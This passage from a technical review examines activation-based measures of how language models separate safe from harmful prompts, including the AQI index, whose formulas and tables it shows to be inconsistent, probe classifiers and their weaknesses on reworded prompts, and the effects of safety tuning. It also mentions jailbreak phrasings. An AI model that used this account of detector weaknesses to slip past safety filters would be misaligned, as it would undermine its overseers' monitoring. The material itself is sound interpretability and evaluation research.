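| Qwen2.5-7B, after DPO | 5.77 | 0.16% | 0.03% | above 0.99999 |

On this reading, safe and unsafe prompts were already almost perfectly separable in the 7B model's activations before preference tuning. DPO more than doubled the distance between the two groups, but it could at most remove the remaining classification error of about 4%, a change that would be hard to detect in a test with 200 prompts. Two teams studying the same pair of models could therefore report a large effect of tuning or almost none, depending on whether they measured distance or classification accuracy.

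The percentages depend on the Gaussian assumption, which is least reliable in the tails, where errors this rare occur. Real sets of harmful prompts mix topics and may form several clusters instead of a single Gaussian. The percentages are best treated as a way to interpret the separation scale, and a researcher who wants the actual error rate should measure it on new prompts.

Despite the saturation, the extra distance might still help when a prompt is unlike those in the test set, as a jailbreak prompt usually is. Measures computed on ordinary prompts can't show whether it does, so this would have to be tested with attacks.

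### The Alignment Quality Index

In June 2025, Borah, Sharma and colleagues proposed the Alignment Quality Index (AQI) in *Beyond Refusals*, which uses separation to rate models. They argue that refusal rates and automated judges assess only outputs, and so can miss a model that gives safe answers without representing the difference between safe and unsafe requests. AQI is meant to detect such a model from its activations.

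The first step combines all layers into one vector. For a prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the pooled activation is

$$\tilde h(x,y) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\alpha_\ell\,h_\ell(x,y), \qquad \alpha_\ell \ge 0, \quad \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell = 1$$

The model itself stays frozen, and training adjusts only the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$. The loss is

$$\sum_{(s,u)}\max\big(0,\; M - \lVert\tilde h_s - \tilde h_u\rVert\big)$$

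which penalises every pair of a safe and an unsafe example that lie closer together than a margin $M$. In the weights that Borah and colleagues plot for a 30-layer model, layers 11 to 24 hold about 60% of the total and the first five layers almost nothing.

The second step scores the pooled vectors:

$$\mathrm{AQI} = \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{\mathrm{XBI}} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\mathrm{CHI}$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ by default. The stated reason for using two indices is that XBI captures local compactness and CHI the global arrangement.

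Borah and colleagues built LITMUS, a benchmark of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts. The safe prompts, such as "What is the capital of Norway?", come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The unsafe prompts come from two safety datasets and a hate-speech test, so the two halves differ in subject and style as well as in safety. Later variants add paraphrases and jailbreak versions.

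The main comparison uses versions of Llama-2-Chat 7B that received different further training, and a 500-pair subset of LITMUS. G-Eval is a rating by GPT-4 against a rubric, and the judge score comes from a second automated judge. All values are normalised from 0 to 1.

| Condition | AQI | G-Eval | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on OpenAssistant conversations | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| RLHF on Anthropic's helpful–harmless pairs | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
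| Supervised tuning with no safety data | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| DPO model under adversarial prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

AQI stays within 0.05 of both behavioural scores. But the last row repeats the first model with different prompts, so the ranking covers only three models. All three also start from a chat model that had already had safety training. And close agreement with judges can't show that AQI detects what judges miss.

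That claim rests on cases where the scores diverge. In one, Borah and colleagues trained the DPO model further on ordinary chat conversations from ShareGPT. AQI dropped from 0.85 to 0.68, while G-Eval fell only from 0.83 to 0.82 and the judge score from 0.80 to 0.79. They interpret the drop in AQI as a sign that alignment is eroding before the outputs show it.

The drop in AQI is a warning only if behaviour gets worse later, which a comparison of two checkpoints can't show. The paper's own results give some reason to doubt that reading. The model tuned without safety data had nearly the same AQI, 0.65, but a G-Eval score of 0.60 instead of 0.82, so two models with almost equal separation behaved quite differently. The drop may instead be a change in geometry with little bearing on what the model does.

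### Testing the index

For two groups of equal size, the two terms of AQI contain the same information. The average $\mu$ of all prompts is then the midpoint between the centroids, so each centroid lies $D/2$ from it, and

$$B = \frac N2\left(\frac D2\right)^2 + \frac N2\left(\frac D2\right)^2 = \frac{N D^2}{4}$$

Putting this into the definition of CHI gives

$$\mathrm{CHI} = \frac{N D^2}{4W}(N-2) = \frac{N-2}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{\mathrm{XBI}}$$

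and therefore

$$\mathrm{AQI} = \left[\lambda + (1-\lambda)\frac{N-2}{4}\right]\frac{1}{\mathrm{XBI}}$$

The bracket doesn't depend on the model, so changing $\lambda$ rescales every score by the same factor and doesn't change the order of models scored on the same number of prompts. With 500 prompts per group and $\lambda = 0.5$, CHI makes up 99.6% of the total. If the groups differ in size, the constant becomes $(N-2)\,n_S n_U/N^2$, but the two terms remain proportional.

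The printed formulas therefore can't support the argument for combining CHI and XBI. Borah and colleagues report that CHI alone favoured overly cautious models and XBI alone favoured overconfident ones, but the two indices must rank models identically on the same vectors. They also describe XBI as sensitive to unsafe examples that intrude on the safe cluster, but XBI contains only $W$ and $D$, with no special term for prompts near the boundary. The indices also lack the affine invariance that the paper ascribes to them, since stretching one axis changed both in the example above.

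The CHI and XBI values reported in a table on batch size don't fit the identity either, because their product doesn't equal $(N-2)/4$.

| Batch size | Reported CHI | Reported XBI | Product | $(N-2)/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24.6 | 0.087 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 32 | 21.3 | 0.092 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 18.9 | 0.095 | 1.8 | 15.5 |
| 128 | 18.2 | 0.097 | 1.8 | 31.5 |

If the batch size refers to each group separately, the mismatch is even larger. So at least one of the columns must come from a different formula or different vectors.

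The appendix contains more than one definition, which could explain how this happened. One passage defines AQI as a product, $(\mathrm{CHI}/\mathrm{CHI_{max}})^\lambda\,(e^{-\mathrm{XBI}})^{1-\lambda}$, instead of a sum. This version stays on a small scale, but by the identity it too depends only on XBI once the number of prompts is fixed. Another passage redefines XBI using the smallest distance between a safe and an unsafe example, so a larger value means better separation. Reproducing the 0.85 would first require finding out which definition produced it.

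Training chooses the layer weights to push safe and unsafe examples apart, and AQI then scores how far apart those groups are, so the score could partly reflect overfitting. With about 30 non-negative weights that sum to 1, the room for overfitting is limited, and scoring new prompts would deal with most of it. Comparing two checkpoints is harder. If each gets its own weights, AQI scores each on a mixture of layers chosen to increase its separation. If both use the weights learned on the first, a lower score for the second might mean only that the separation has moved to other layers.

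The jailbreak case contains a plainer error. The table gives an AQI of 0.34 for direct unsafe requests and 0.42 for the same requests with phrases such as "for educational use only" added. An arrow wrongly marks this rise as a fall, and it remains in the version that Borah and colleagues published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025. The accompanying text claims only that AQI stays low while G-Eval jumps from 0.32 to 0.81, which the numbers support.

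The appendix reports that jailbreak prompts lower AQI from 0.91 to 0.34 in TinyLLaMA and to 0.73 in LLaMA-65B. All nine models in that test score exactly 0.91 on clean prompts, but in the paraphrasing test the same models range from 0.58 to 0.81 on the original LITMUS prompts. Rescaling may explain the identical starting values, but if so, those values don't show how the models differ before an attack.

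Borah and colleagues also present AQI as unaffected by the randomness of text generation. When the sampling temperature, which controls that randomness, rose from 0.2 to 1.0, G-Eval fell from 0.82 to 0.42 but AQI only from 0.84 to 0.81. Temperature does not affect how the model processes the prompt, so a score computed from the prompt alone could not have changed. The small drop suggests that AQI uses the generated answers, as τ does. Its stability is also a drawback, because AQI hardly changed even though the model's answers got much worse by the judges' standards.

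An AQI of 0.70 in Llama-2-7B may not be equivalent to 0.70 in GPT-NeoX, since the models differ in layer count, activation size and tokenisation. Borah and colleagues recommend comparing a model with its own earlier checkpoint or ranking it within its family. Even then, the test conditions must match. The type of prompt alone can shift the score by up to 0.12, and raising the batch size from 16 to 128 lowered it from 0.76 to 0.65. Both effects are larger than the 0.07 difference between the DPO and RLHF models.

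Given the identity, a researcher could report $D/R$ on held-out prompts at each layer. This would keep all the information in the printed AQI formula without using the learned weights.

### Newer designs

Recent work has moved away from using a single index. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) built a harmful-prompt classifier whose parts can be examined separately. At each layer, they take the hidden state of the last prompt token and compute three margins, all positive on the safe side. The centroid margin is the same as τ. The neighbour margin replaces the distances to the centroids with average cosine distances to the nearest unsafe and safe training prompts. The linear margin is the score of a probe trained at that layer.

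Each margin forms a curve across the layers. Thirteen numbers summarise each curve's position relative to the boundary, its change from layer to layer, and its rough shape. A logistic regression then uses all 39 numbers from the three margins to classify the prompt as safe or unsafe. The centroid margin avoids the self-scoring problem of τ because the centroids come from training prompts and the scores from test prompts.

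Sim and Park tested nine instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters on seven safety benchmarks. Geometry-Lite reached an average AUROC of 0.955, against 0.941 for the best single-layer probe. Stacking the linear scores of all layers did about as well, at 0.954, so the advantage of Geometry-Lite's 39 features is that they show where the useful signal comes from. Most of it came from which side of the boundary a prompt lay on and how consistent this was across layers, while movement between layers added little.

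Geometry-Lite and the best single-layer probe differed by only 0.014 in AUROC. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 3% of safe prompts, Geometry-Lite caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe ones. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, so it obscures most of this difference, which would matter to anyone running a filter.

The other disagreement is between centroids and probes, and which looks better depends on whether the test prompts resemble the training prompts. Projecting each layer's activations onto the line between the centroids and stacking the results gave an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.954 for trained probes. This fits the stretching example, since a probe can discount directions with large but irrelevant spread. When the test prompts came from an unfamiliar benchmark, however, the centroid-based geometry kept its separation more reliably on the hardest sets,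 evidently because the probes had learned some features specific to their training prompts.

Geometry-Lite classifies prompts, whereas *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rates whole models without generating any text. It records hidden states just before the model would reply, at successive points in a conversation or as a single prompt gets longer. Each sequence of states forms a path, and *N-GLARE* collects these paths for benign conversations, jailbreak attempts, plain queries and an idealised refusal.

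PCA on the benign states gives a low-dimensional region of normal behaviour. At every step of a path, N-GLARE computes the angle between the direction of movement and the direction leading away from that region. A small angle means that the path is leaving it. The method then compares the distributions of these angles, for example between jailbreak and benign paths, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence

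$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution departs from another. Angles don't depend on activation scale, which helps when comparing models. But the divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$, so it saturates once the distributions stop overlapping, much as AUROC does.

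Across more than 40 models and 20 attack strategies, Lin, Yang and colleagues report that N-GLARE's rankings closely match those from conventional red-teaming, in which testers attack a model and grade its answers. N-GLARE needed less than 1% of the tokens and running time. Among variants of Qwen3-4B, the version safety-trained with reinforcement learning separated jailbreak from benign paths more clearly than the base version or a version with its alignment removed. The study compares separation with behaviour much more broadly than AQI's main table, which uses three models. Its results support using separation as a quick first screen, but they don't establish whether the relationship is causal.

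All the measures so far test only whether harmful and safe inputs differ. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal) also tests consistency. It uses a probe trained without labels to check whether the model's representation of a harmful or safe statement stays coherent when the statement's polarity is reversed. A model could separate harmful from safe statements by their vocabulary and still fail this test.

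## What besides safety can raise a separation score?

A centroid is the average of a group of prompts' activations, so it reflects everything the prompts have in common. If the unsafe prompts in a test set are also ruder than the safe ones, or more often commands than questions, those differences push the centroids apart along with the difference in harmfulness. A distance or overlap score doesn't separate these effects.

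A difference in style between the safe and unsafe prompts can distort a comparison of two models even when both read the same prompts, because tuning can change how much style separates the centroids. Suppose that in a base model harm separates the centroids by 3 units and style separates them by 4, in a perpendicular direction. The distance is then $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. If tuning doubles the style difference and leaves the harm difference unchanged, the distance rises to 8.5, a 71% increase that has nothing to do with safety. If tuning doubles only the harm difference, the distance rises to 7.2, a 44% increase.

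### Prompts from different sources

The safe and unsafe halves of LITMUS, the benchmark behind AQI, differ in subject and style, as the 20 samples that Borah and colleagues print from each half show. A typical safe sample is "Which planet is known as the 'Red Planet'?", and a typical unsafe one is "Provide a script for phishing bank credentials". Seven of the safe samples are questions, compared with three of the unsafe ones, and no safe sample concerns crime, hatred or sex. A model that sorted prompts only by subject would therefore score well. The source of the safe samples is also unclear. Borah and colleagues credit all of them to MMLU, but one asks for a fable about talking animals, which seems unlikely to come from a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

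The choice of safe prompts can determine the result. *What Intermediate Layers Know* shows this in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, using a signal other than centroid distance. At layer 22 of 32, the method converts the hidden state at each token into a prediction of the next token and computes its entropy (uncertainty). The score is the share of token-to-token steps at which entropy falls. The table gives the AUROC of this score for three collections of harmful requests (the columns) against three collections of harmless ones.

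| Harmless prompts | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (everyday requests) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| WildJailbreak, benign part | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| JailbreakBench, benign part | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The average is 0.941 over the first two rows and 0.348 over the last. JailbreakBench's benign prompts touch on sensitive themes, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. *What Intermediate Layers Know* attributes the drop to overlap between the two groups, but overlap alone would only lower the AUROC to 0.5. The AUROC of 0.09 means the harmless prompt scores as more harmful in 91% of comparisons. The entropy trend must therefore follow something other than harm, perhaps length or sentence form. The study leaves comparisons with length and topic baselines to future work.

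Some of the confusion may come from the labels. One of the "benign" JailbreakBench prompts asks for an email that gets a user to enter login credentials, which many people would call phishing. Benign prompts from a safety dataset also aren't necessarily hard to separate from harmful requests. In the WildJailbreak row, the score separated them even more easily than it separated everyday chat.

The natural remedy is to pair each unsafe prompt with a similar safe one. The "How to" questions of Zheng and colleagues, which shared a verb, are a simple version. *REINS* (2026) goes further with 900 harmful requests, each hidden in a plausible scenario and generated together with a safe counterpart from the same scenario. For example, the counterpart to a penetration attack might be a legitimate security audit. Checkers then confirm by hand that both versions share the setting, the role and, where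 possible, the main entities. They revise a pair if the safe version strays too far from the subject or still implies the harmful goal.

### What a word count can already do

Harmful prompts tend to use different words from harmless ones, and a very simple classifier can exploit this. Naive Bayes gives prompt $x$ the score

$$\log\frac{P(U)}{P(S)} + \sum_w n_w(x)\,\log\frac{P(w\mid U)}{P(w\mid S)}$$

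where $U$ and $S$ stand for unsafe and safe, $n_w(x)$ counts how often word $w$ occurs in the prompt, and the probabilities come from counts in the training data. A word that is 20 times as common in unsafe prompts adds about 3 each time it appears. The classifier ignores word order, although versions that count pairs or triples of words recover a little of it.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared this Naive Bayes method with probes on the last token's hidden state, using pairs of public malicious and benign prompt datasets. Naive Bayes reached 84% to 100% accuracy, and above 95% for most pairs, while the probes exceeded 98%. On such data, a probe's success is weak evidence that the activations represent anything beyond vocabulary. The similar accuracy doesn't show that the probe relies on vocabulary either, because two methods can both come close to 100%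 for different reasons.

The easy information is available as early as the first layer. Probes there scored 94% to 98%, although a model has had very little chance to combine words into a meaning by that point.

Prompts that word counts misclassify are more informative. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses this kind of test to study which capabilities a query requires, rather than safety. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B got every label right for 94% of ordinary test queries, 8 percentage points more than the best text-only baseline. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60% and the best baseline to 39%. The activations evidently contain more than surface cues, since the probe still outperformed the baseline, but they also contain those cues, since the probe lost 34 points when the wording was misleading.

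A researcher can filter for harmful prompts whose vocabulary resembles that of benign ones. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) starts from 161,430 harmful prompts in WildJailbreak and repeatedly trains a classifier on weighted word counts to distinguish them from benign prompts. Each round keeps the half that the classifier separates least well. Removing near-duplicates and infeasible requests leaves 13,527 prompts. A harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful is also hard to separate, so filtering probably concentrates labelling errors. The study takes its harm labels from WildJailbreak without checking each prompt.

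τ can face the same test. Ranking held-out prompts by τ gives an AUROC, which a researcher can compare with the AUROC of a word-count classifier on the same prompts. If τ does no better, the gap may reflect vocabulary alone.

### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

A probe that detects harm itself should also recognise harmful prompts from collections it was not trained on. Wang and colleagues trained probes on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and malicious prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on other collections, in seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

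They also trained probes on each of four malicious sets and rewrote the prompts in two steps. First, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content but kept the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Then it paraphrased the result to change the sentence form. Both versions are harmless. The last row of the table uses XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words, as in "How to kill a Python process".

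| Test prompts | Right answer | Share the probes got right |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training collections | both | 99–100% |
| Dolly, ordinary instructions | benign | 79–95% |
| HarmBench | malicious | 0–31% |
| AdvBench | malicious | 0.4–43% |
| Malicious prompts with harmful content replaced | benign | 8–37% |
| The same, paraphrased | benign | 83–100% |
| XSTest, safe part | benign | 20–60% |

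Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned sentence patterns and trigger words instead of harm. The replacement test is good evidence that they learned sentence patterns. The probes classified at least 63% of the harmless rewrites as malicious, and the classification of most of them changed after a paraphrase, so the probes must have been using the form of the rewrites.

Guessing would classify half of the harmful prompts correctly, so near-zero accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench means that the probe systematically placed their prompts with Alpaca. This is probably because HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of commands, as Alpaca does, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe trained to separate Alpaca from ForbiddenQuestions can succeed by separating commands from questions, because its training data include no harmless prompts in the form of the harmful ones.

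The experiment shows that probes trained on standard datasets learn to detect something other than harm, but not that the models fail to represent harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly. The harmless prompts in that test were ordinary ones from Alpaca and Dolly, so the result doesn't establish how the models would judge the harmless rewrites.

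The same problem affects scores that involve no training. The line between the centroids of AdvBench and Alpaca reflects every difference between the two collections, including that AdvBench's commands are about crime and Alpaca's are about other things. In Wang and colleagues' two-dimensional plots, the harmless rewrites lie among the malicious originals, so a τ computed from the AdvBench and Alpaca centroids could well count the rewrites as unsafe.

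A probe trained on many datasets still scores lower on unfamiliar ones, but the drop is milder. *When Benchmarks Lie* proposes leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, in which a probe trains on all but one of 18 datasets and is tested on the remaining one. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) applies this method to 13 benchmarks and cites an earlier study by Fomin in which pooled AUROC was 0.08 to 0.16 lower on unfamiliar datasets.

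The choice of metric accounts for part of the contrast. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold. If every prompt from a new collection scores lower than the training prompts, accuracy on the harmful ones can drop to zero even if they still score higher than the harmless ones. A uniform shift like this leaves the AUROC unchanged because it preserves the ranking. The ranking is usually what matters for separation research, but someone running a filter also needs the threshold to work on new prompts.

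David and Fomin also tested how well a direction for malicious input transfers to a source left out of training. The AUROC was 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 in Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.74 in Gemma-4-12B. So in the first two models, malicious prompts from different sources share something that is not specific to one dataset. David and Fomin do not claim that this shared feature is harmfulness, and it could be a common style.

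### Recognised harm or intended refusal

Matching the prompts removes differences in style and topic, but a safety-tuned model still refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. In ordinary data, recognition of harm and refusal therefore nearly always occur together. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by collecting harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. None of these instructions used jailbreak wording.

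Zhao and colleagues built one reference cluster from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless instructions that it accepted. For each exception, meaning a harmful instruction the model accepted or a harmless one it refused, they calculated at every layer how much closer it lay to one cluster than to the other, as τ does. They found that prompts group by harm at the end of the instruction and by the model's response at the end of the template. They also checked neighbouring positions, and only at the last instruction token did both kinds of exception group by harm in all the models they studied. Reading activations one token earlier or later can therefore change what a separation score measures.

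Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the result at the template position. A model might misjudge the exceptions, in which case the clusters would still follow the model's own assessment of harm. They tested this with the steering experiment mentioned earlier. After the instruction, they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also report that the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, so they are almost perpendicular.

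A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" answers the question here and is not a refusal, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words the model has learned to use when it refuses. Refusal would still be distinct from harmfulness, but this explanation suggests that activations at the end of the template may reflect an upcoming "Sorry" or "No" more than a considered decision to decline.

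A base model has had no training in refusal, so tuning is likely to widen the gap at the end of the template through refusal alone, even if the model recognises harm no better than before. The end of the instruction is a better place to look for a change in recognition, although Zhao and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models, not base models. Training may also change how the harm and refusal directions relate. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that deliberately couples them, so a position that mainly reflects harm in one model may reflect both in another.

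### Templates, last tokens and activation size

Zhao and colleagues observed that models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. The template is part of how a tuned model refuses, but the base version has usually not been trained on one. Comparing the two models' activations with each in its usual format therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the extra tokens.

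David and Fomin's main experiment shows roughly how much extra tokens can matter. They appended short texts after the user's message and trained a probe on the last token, leaving the model unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by 3.8 points. Asking it to classify the input as A or B, without explaining the letters, raised it by 3.6. An irrelevant fact about the ocean made almost no difference in Llama but added 1.3 points in Gemma.

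A small change in the average can hide large changes on individual datasets. An instruction to read the message carefully and answer completely lowered Llama's average by only 0.4 points, but the AUROC fell from 83 to 63 on one dataset and rose on others. Since this instruction doesn't mention harm, a chat template or default system prompt might also shift the scores. The format can vary even for a single model. *Which Words a Model Fears* notes that switching off reasoning in Qwen3.5 models leaves an empty reasoning block in the template, which puts extra tokens between the request and the answer.

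Using the same format for both models is better, but neither format suits both. The tuned model is outside its normal conditions and refuses less without a template, while the base model may never have learned the markers that a template adds. It is safest to run both models in both formats. The effect of training is then the difference between the models within each format, and if this difference varies between formats, the result depends on the template.

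The hidden state at the last token of an instruction retains some trace of that token. If most harmful prompts end in a word and most harmless ones end in a question mark, the final tokens alone will make the two groups differ at that position. Ending every prompt with the same punctuation mark removes this difference.

Tuning can also change the overall size of the activations. A scale-free measure such as $D/R$ corrects for this but not for the other confounds, because a difference in topic or format raises $D/R$ just as a difference in harm does.

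### How to compare a base model with its tuned versions

A researcher who wants to know whether preference tuning widened the gap in a particular model can deal with most of the problems above with the following procedure.

1. Write matched pairs, one harmful and one harmless prompt each, with the same setting, sentence form, approximate length and final punctuation. Train a word-count classifier on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. If it does much better than chance, rewrite the pairs that give it the most help.

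2. Add a control comparison between two sets of harmless prompts that differ in style, such as exam questions and chat requests. If tuning raises $D/R$ by half for the harmful–harmless pairs and by half for the control as well, it has probably sharpened distinctions in general.

3. Obtain a checkpoint after each training stage, all descended from the same base model. In the pipeline that Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, use, safety examples enter during supervised tuning, before DPO begins. Comparing only the base model with the final one would credit DPO with whatever the supervised stage had already done.

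4. Run every checkpoint on the same prompts, with and without the template. Record the hidden state at the end of the instruction and, where there is a template, at its end. Leave out generated text.

5. Split the pairs into halves $A$ and $B$, keeping both members of a pair together. Compute centroids on one half and τ on the other, then swap. The squared centroid distance can use both halves:

$$\widehat{D^2} = (\mu^S_A - \mu^U_A)^\top(\mu^S_B - \mu^U_B)$$

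Because the halves are independent, this averages to the true $D^2$. Dividing it by $R^2$ makes it scale-free, and the AUROC of held-out τ is worth reporting next to it.

6. Swap the labels "safe" and "unsafe" at random within pairs, recompute everything, including any choice of the best layer, and repeat about 1,000 times. Swapping within pairs preserves the matching, which an ordinary shuffle would break.

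7. Repeat the measurement on several datasets, including benign prompts on sensitive themes. Then compute centroids on one dataset and score the prompts of another. A gap that disappears in this second test probably belonged to the first dataset.

8. Repeat the training itself where the budget allows. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models and found that the post-training seed, which changed only the order of the examples, accounted for 19% of the variance in how often jailbreak prompts succeeded. They measured behaviour and not activations, but separation scores may vary between runs too, and a single checkpoint per stage can't show by how much.

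An increase in the separation score is evidence that preference tuning had an effect if it occurs between the supervised checkpoint and the preference-tuned one, appears in both formats, and is larger than both the change in the control and the changes that shuffled labels produce. If the increase appears only at the end of the template, the more likely explanation is that the model has become more inclined to refuse.

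## Does safety fine-tuning widen the gap in a controlled experiment?

Published chat models combine several stages of tuning, so Jain and colleagues trained a small model to isolate the effect of safety tuning. They invented a language for it, decided which inputs counted as unsafe, and gave copies of the model different kinds of safety tuning. The tuning widened the gap between safe and unsafe inputs, with DPO and unlearning widening it more than supervised tuning. Because they had the weights from before and after tuning, they could also examine what had changed inside the model.

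### An artificial language

An input in this language has two operators and 15 to 25 operands. Each operator stands for a fixed one-to-one substitution of symbols, and the correct output is the operand string after both substitutions. An operator represents a verb such as "design", and the operands represent its object, such as "cycle" or "bomb".

The operands come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expands a starting symbol into a string through a series of partly random steps. Jain and colleagues divided the symbols at the third of the grammar's six levels into "safe-dominant" and "unsafe-dominant" ones. Whether an input is unsafe depends on both its operators and the kind of symbol its operands came from. The sizes of their operator sets imply the following split for the ten operators in the safety training data.

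| Number of operators | With safe-dominant operands | With unsafe-dominant operands |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | safe | safe |
| 6 | safe | unsafe |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe |

The six operators in the middle row behave like "design", which can be harmless or harmful depending on its object. The last two are closer to "destroy". In an ordinary input, the operators are either both safe or both unsafe for the operands that follow.

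Whether the operands are safe-dominant or unsafe-dominant, safe and unsafe inputs with the same kind of operands never share an operator. The appendix plots τ separately for each kind, so a classifier using only word counts could perfectly separate safe from unsafe inputs in either plot. A gap in one model would therefore prove little. The useful comparison is between models before and after safety tuning, on the same inputs.

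### Six tuned versions of one model

The model has six transformer blocks and about three million parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as Llama-2-7B. Its hidden states have 192 entries and its MLP activations have 768. Jain and colleagues combined pretraining and instruction tuning in one run of 100,000 steps. The run used four grammars in which the same operator could stand for different substitutions, so the model had to use context to determine which one applied.

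Safety tuning took another 10,000 steps and used only one grammar. For a safe input, the preferred answer $y_w$ is the correct output and the rejected answer $y_l$ is a string of null tokens, which stand for a refusal. For an unsafe input, the two answers swap places. Write $\ell(y)$ for the cross-entropy loss on an answer, which is low when the model finds the answer likely, and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for the same loss under the model from before safety tuning. The three methods minimise

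$$\text{Supervised:}\quad \ell(y_w)$$

$$\text{Unlearning:}\quad \ell(y_w) - \gamma\,\ell(y_l)$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)-\ell(y_w)\big] - \gamma\big[\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)-\ell(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

averaged over the data. The last line is the standard DPO loss when γ equals β and the losses are sums over tokens. Jain and colleagues instead searched for values that gave close to 100% accuracy on both safe and unsafe inputs. They settled on β = 0.1 and the values of γ below.

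| Method | γ at learning rate 10⁻⁴ | γ at learning rate 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | none | none |
| Unlearning | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The experiment's version of DPO gives the rejected answer 10 to 50 times less weight than the preferred one. This makes it more like supervised tuning than ordinary DPO is, so the results may understate the effect of the standard loss or differ from it in other ways.

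### The gap by layer and method

All six versions followed at least 98.6% of safe instructions correctly and produced null tokens on nearly all unsafe ones. Although they behaved almost identically on ordinary inputs, their activations differed. The gap in τ was clearest in the deeper layers. It was wider after DPO and unlearning than after supervised tuning, and wider for DPO at the higher learning rate than at the lower one.

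For DPO, the learning-rate comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, because γ was also five times as large at the higher rate, which gave the rejected answers more influence. The ranking of methods doesn't have this problem, since it holds the learning rate fixed.

A larger τ could simply reflect larger activations, but two other checks in the appendix make this unlikely, because scaling every activation by the same factor would not change their results. The first uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters without seeing their labels. In the later layers, its two clusters largely matched the safe and unsafe inputs, and the match was better for DPO and unlearning. The second uses the Fisher criterion, the variation between groups divided by the variation within them, which also rose after safety tuning.

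Some of the widening in τ will still come from the null tokens in the answers, which the model produces only after safety tuning. But Jain and colleagues based their analysis of the weights on the last operand, before the model has written anything, and they also found that safety tuning affects safe and unsafe inputs differently there.

### Where the weight change writes, and what triggers it

Each block's MLP starts with a matrix $W$ that turns 192 numbers into 768. Safety tuning replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta W$. Jain and colleagues focused on $\Delta W$ in the last two blocks, where the clusters were most distinct. They describe the change as minimal, as one would expect from learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining.

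A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into simple parts. Applied to an input $a$, it gives

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the input space, the $u_i$ are the same in the output space, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest. Each part measures how far the input points along $v_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$ and writes it along $u_i$. The $u_i$ therefore show where the weight change writes, and the $v_i$ show which inputs trigger it.

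Because $W$ receives only 192 numbers, its outputs can span at most 192 of the 768 output dimensions. For each $u_i$, Jain and colleagues calculated the sine of its angle to the space of $W$'s outputs. A sine of 0 means $W$ could already write in that direction, and a sine of 1 means the direction is perpendicular to all of $W$'s outputs. The sines were large, so $\Delta W$ writes mostly in directions that $W$ did not use.

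Even a randomly chosen direction in 768 dimensions would have an average squared sine of at least $1 - 192/768 = 0.75$, or a typical sine of about 0.87, so high values are not very surprising. A control model provides stronger evidence. It received further instruction tuning without any null tokens, and its weight change wrote much more into the old outputs. The new directions therefore seem to be connected with learning to refuse and not with fine-tuning in general.

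This finding is usually summarized as safety tuning sending unsafe inputs into the "null space" of the weights. Here the term refers to the null space of the transposed matrix, which contains the directions orthogonal to every output of $W$. The update adds a new component to the activation and leaves the old one in place. The more common meaning of null space, the inputs that a matrix turns into zero, would wrongly suggest that the model erases unsafe requests.

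To find out what triggers the update, Jain and colleagues scaled every $a$ to length 1 and computed $\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)$ at the last operand. The values for the top few directions were large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. This difference grew gradually over the 10,000 steps and was stronger for DPO than for supervised tuning.

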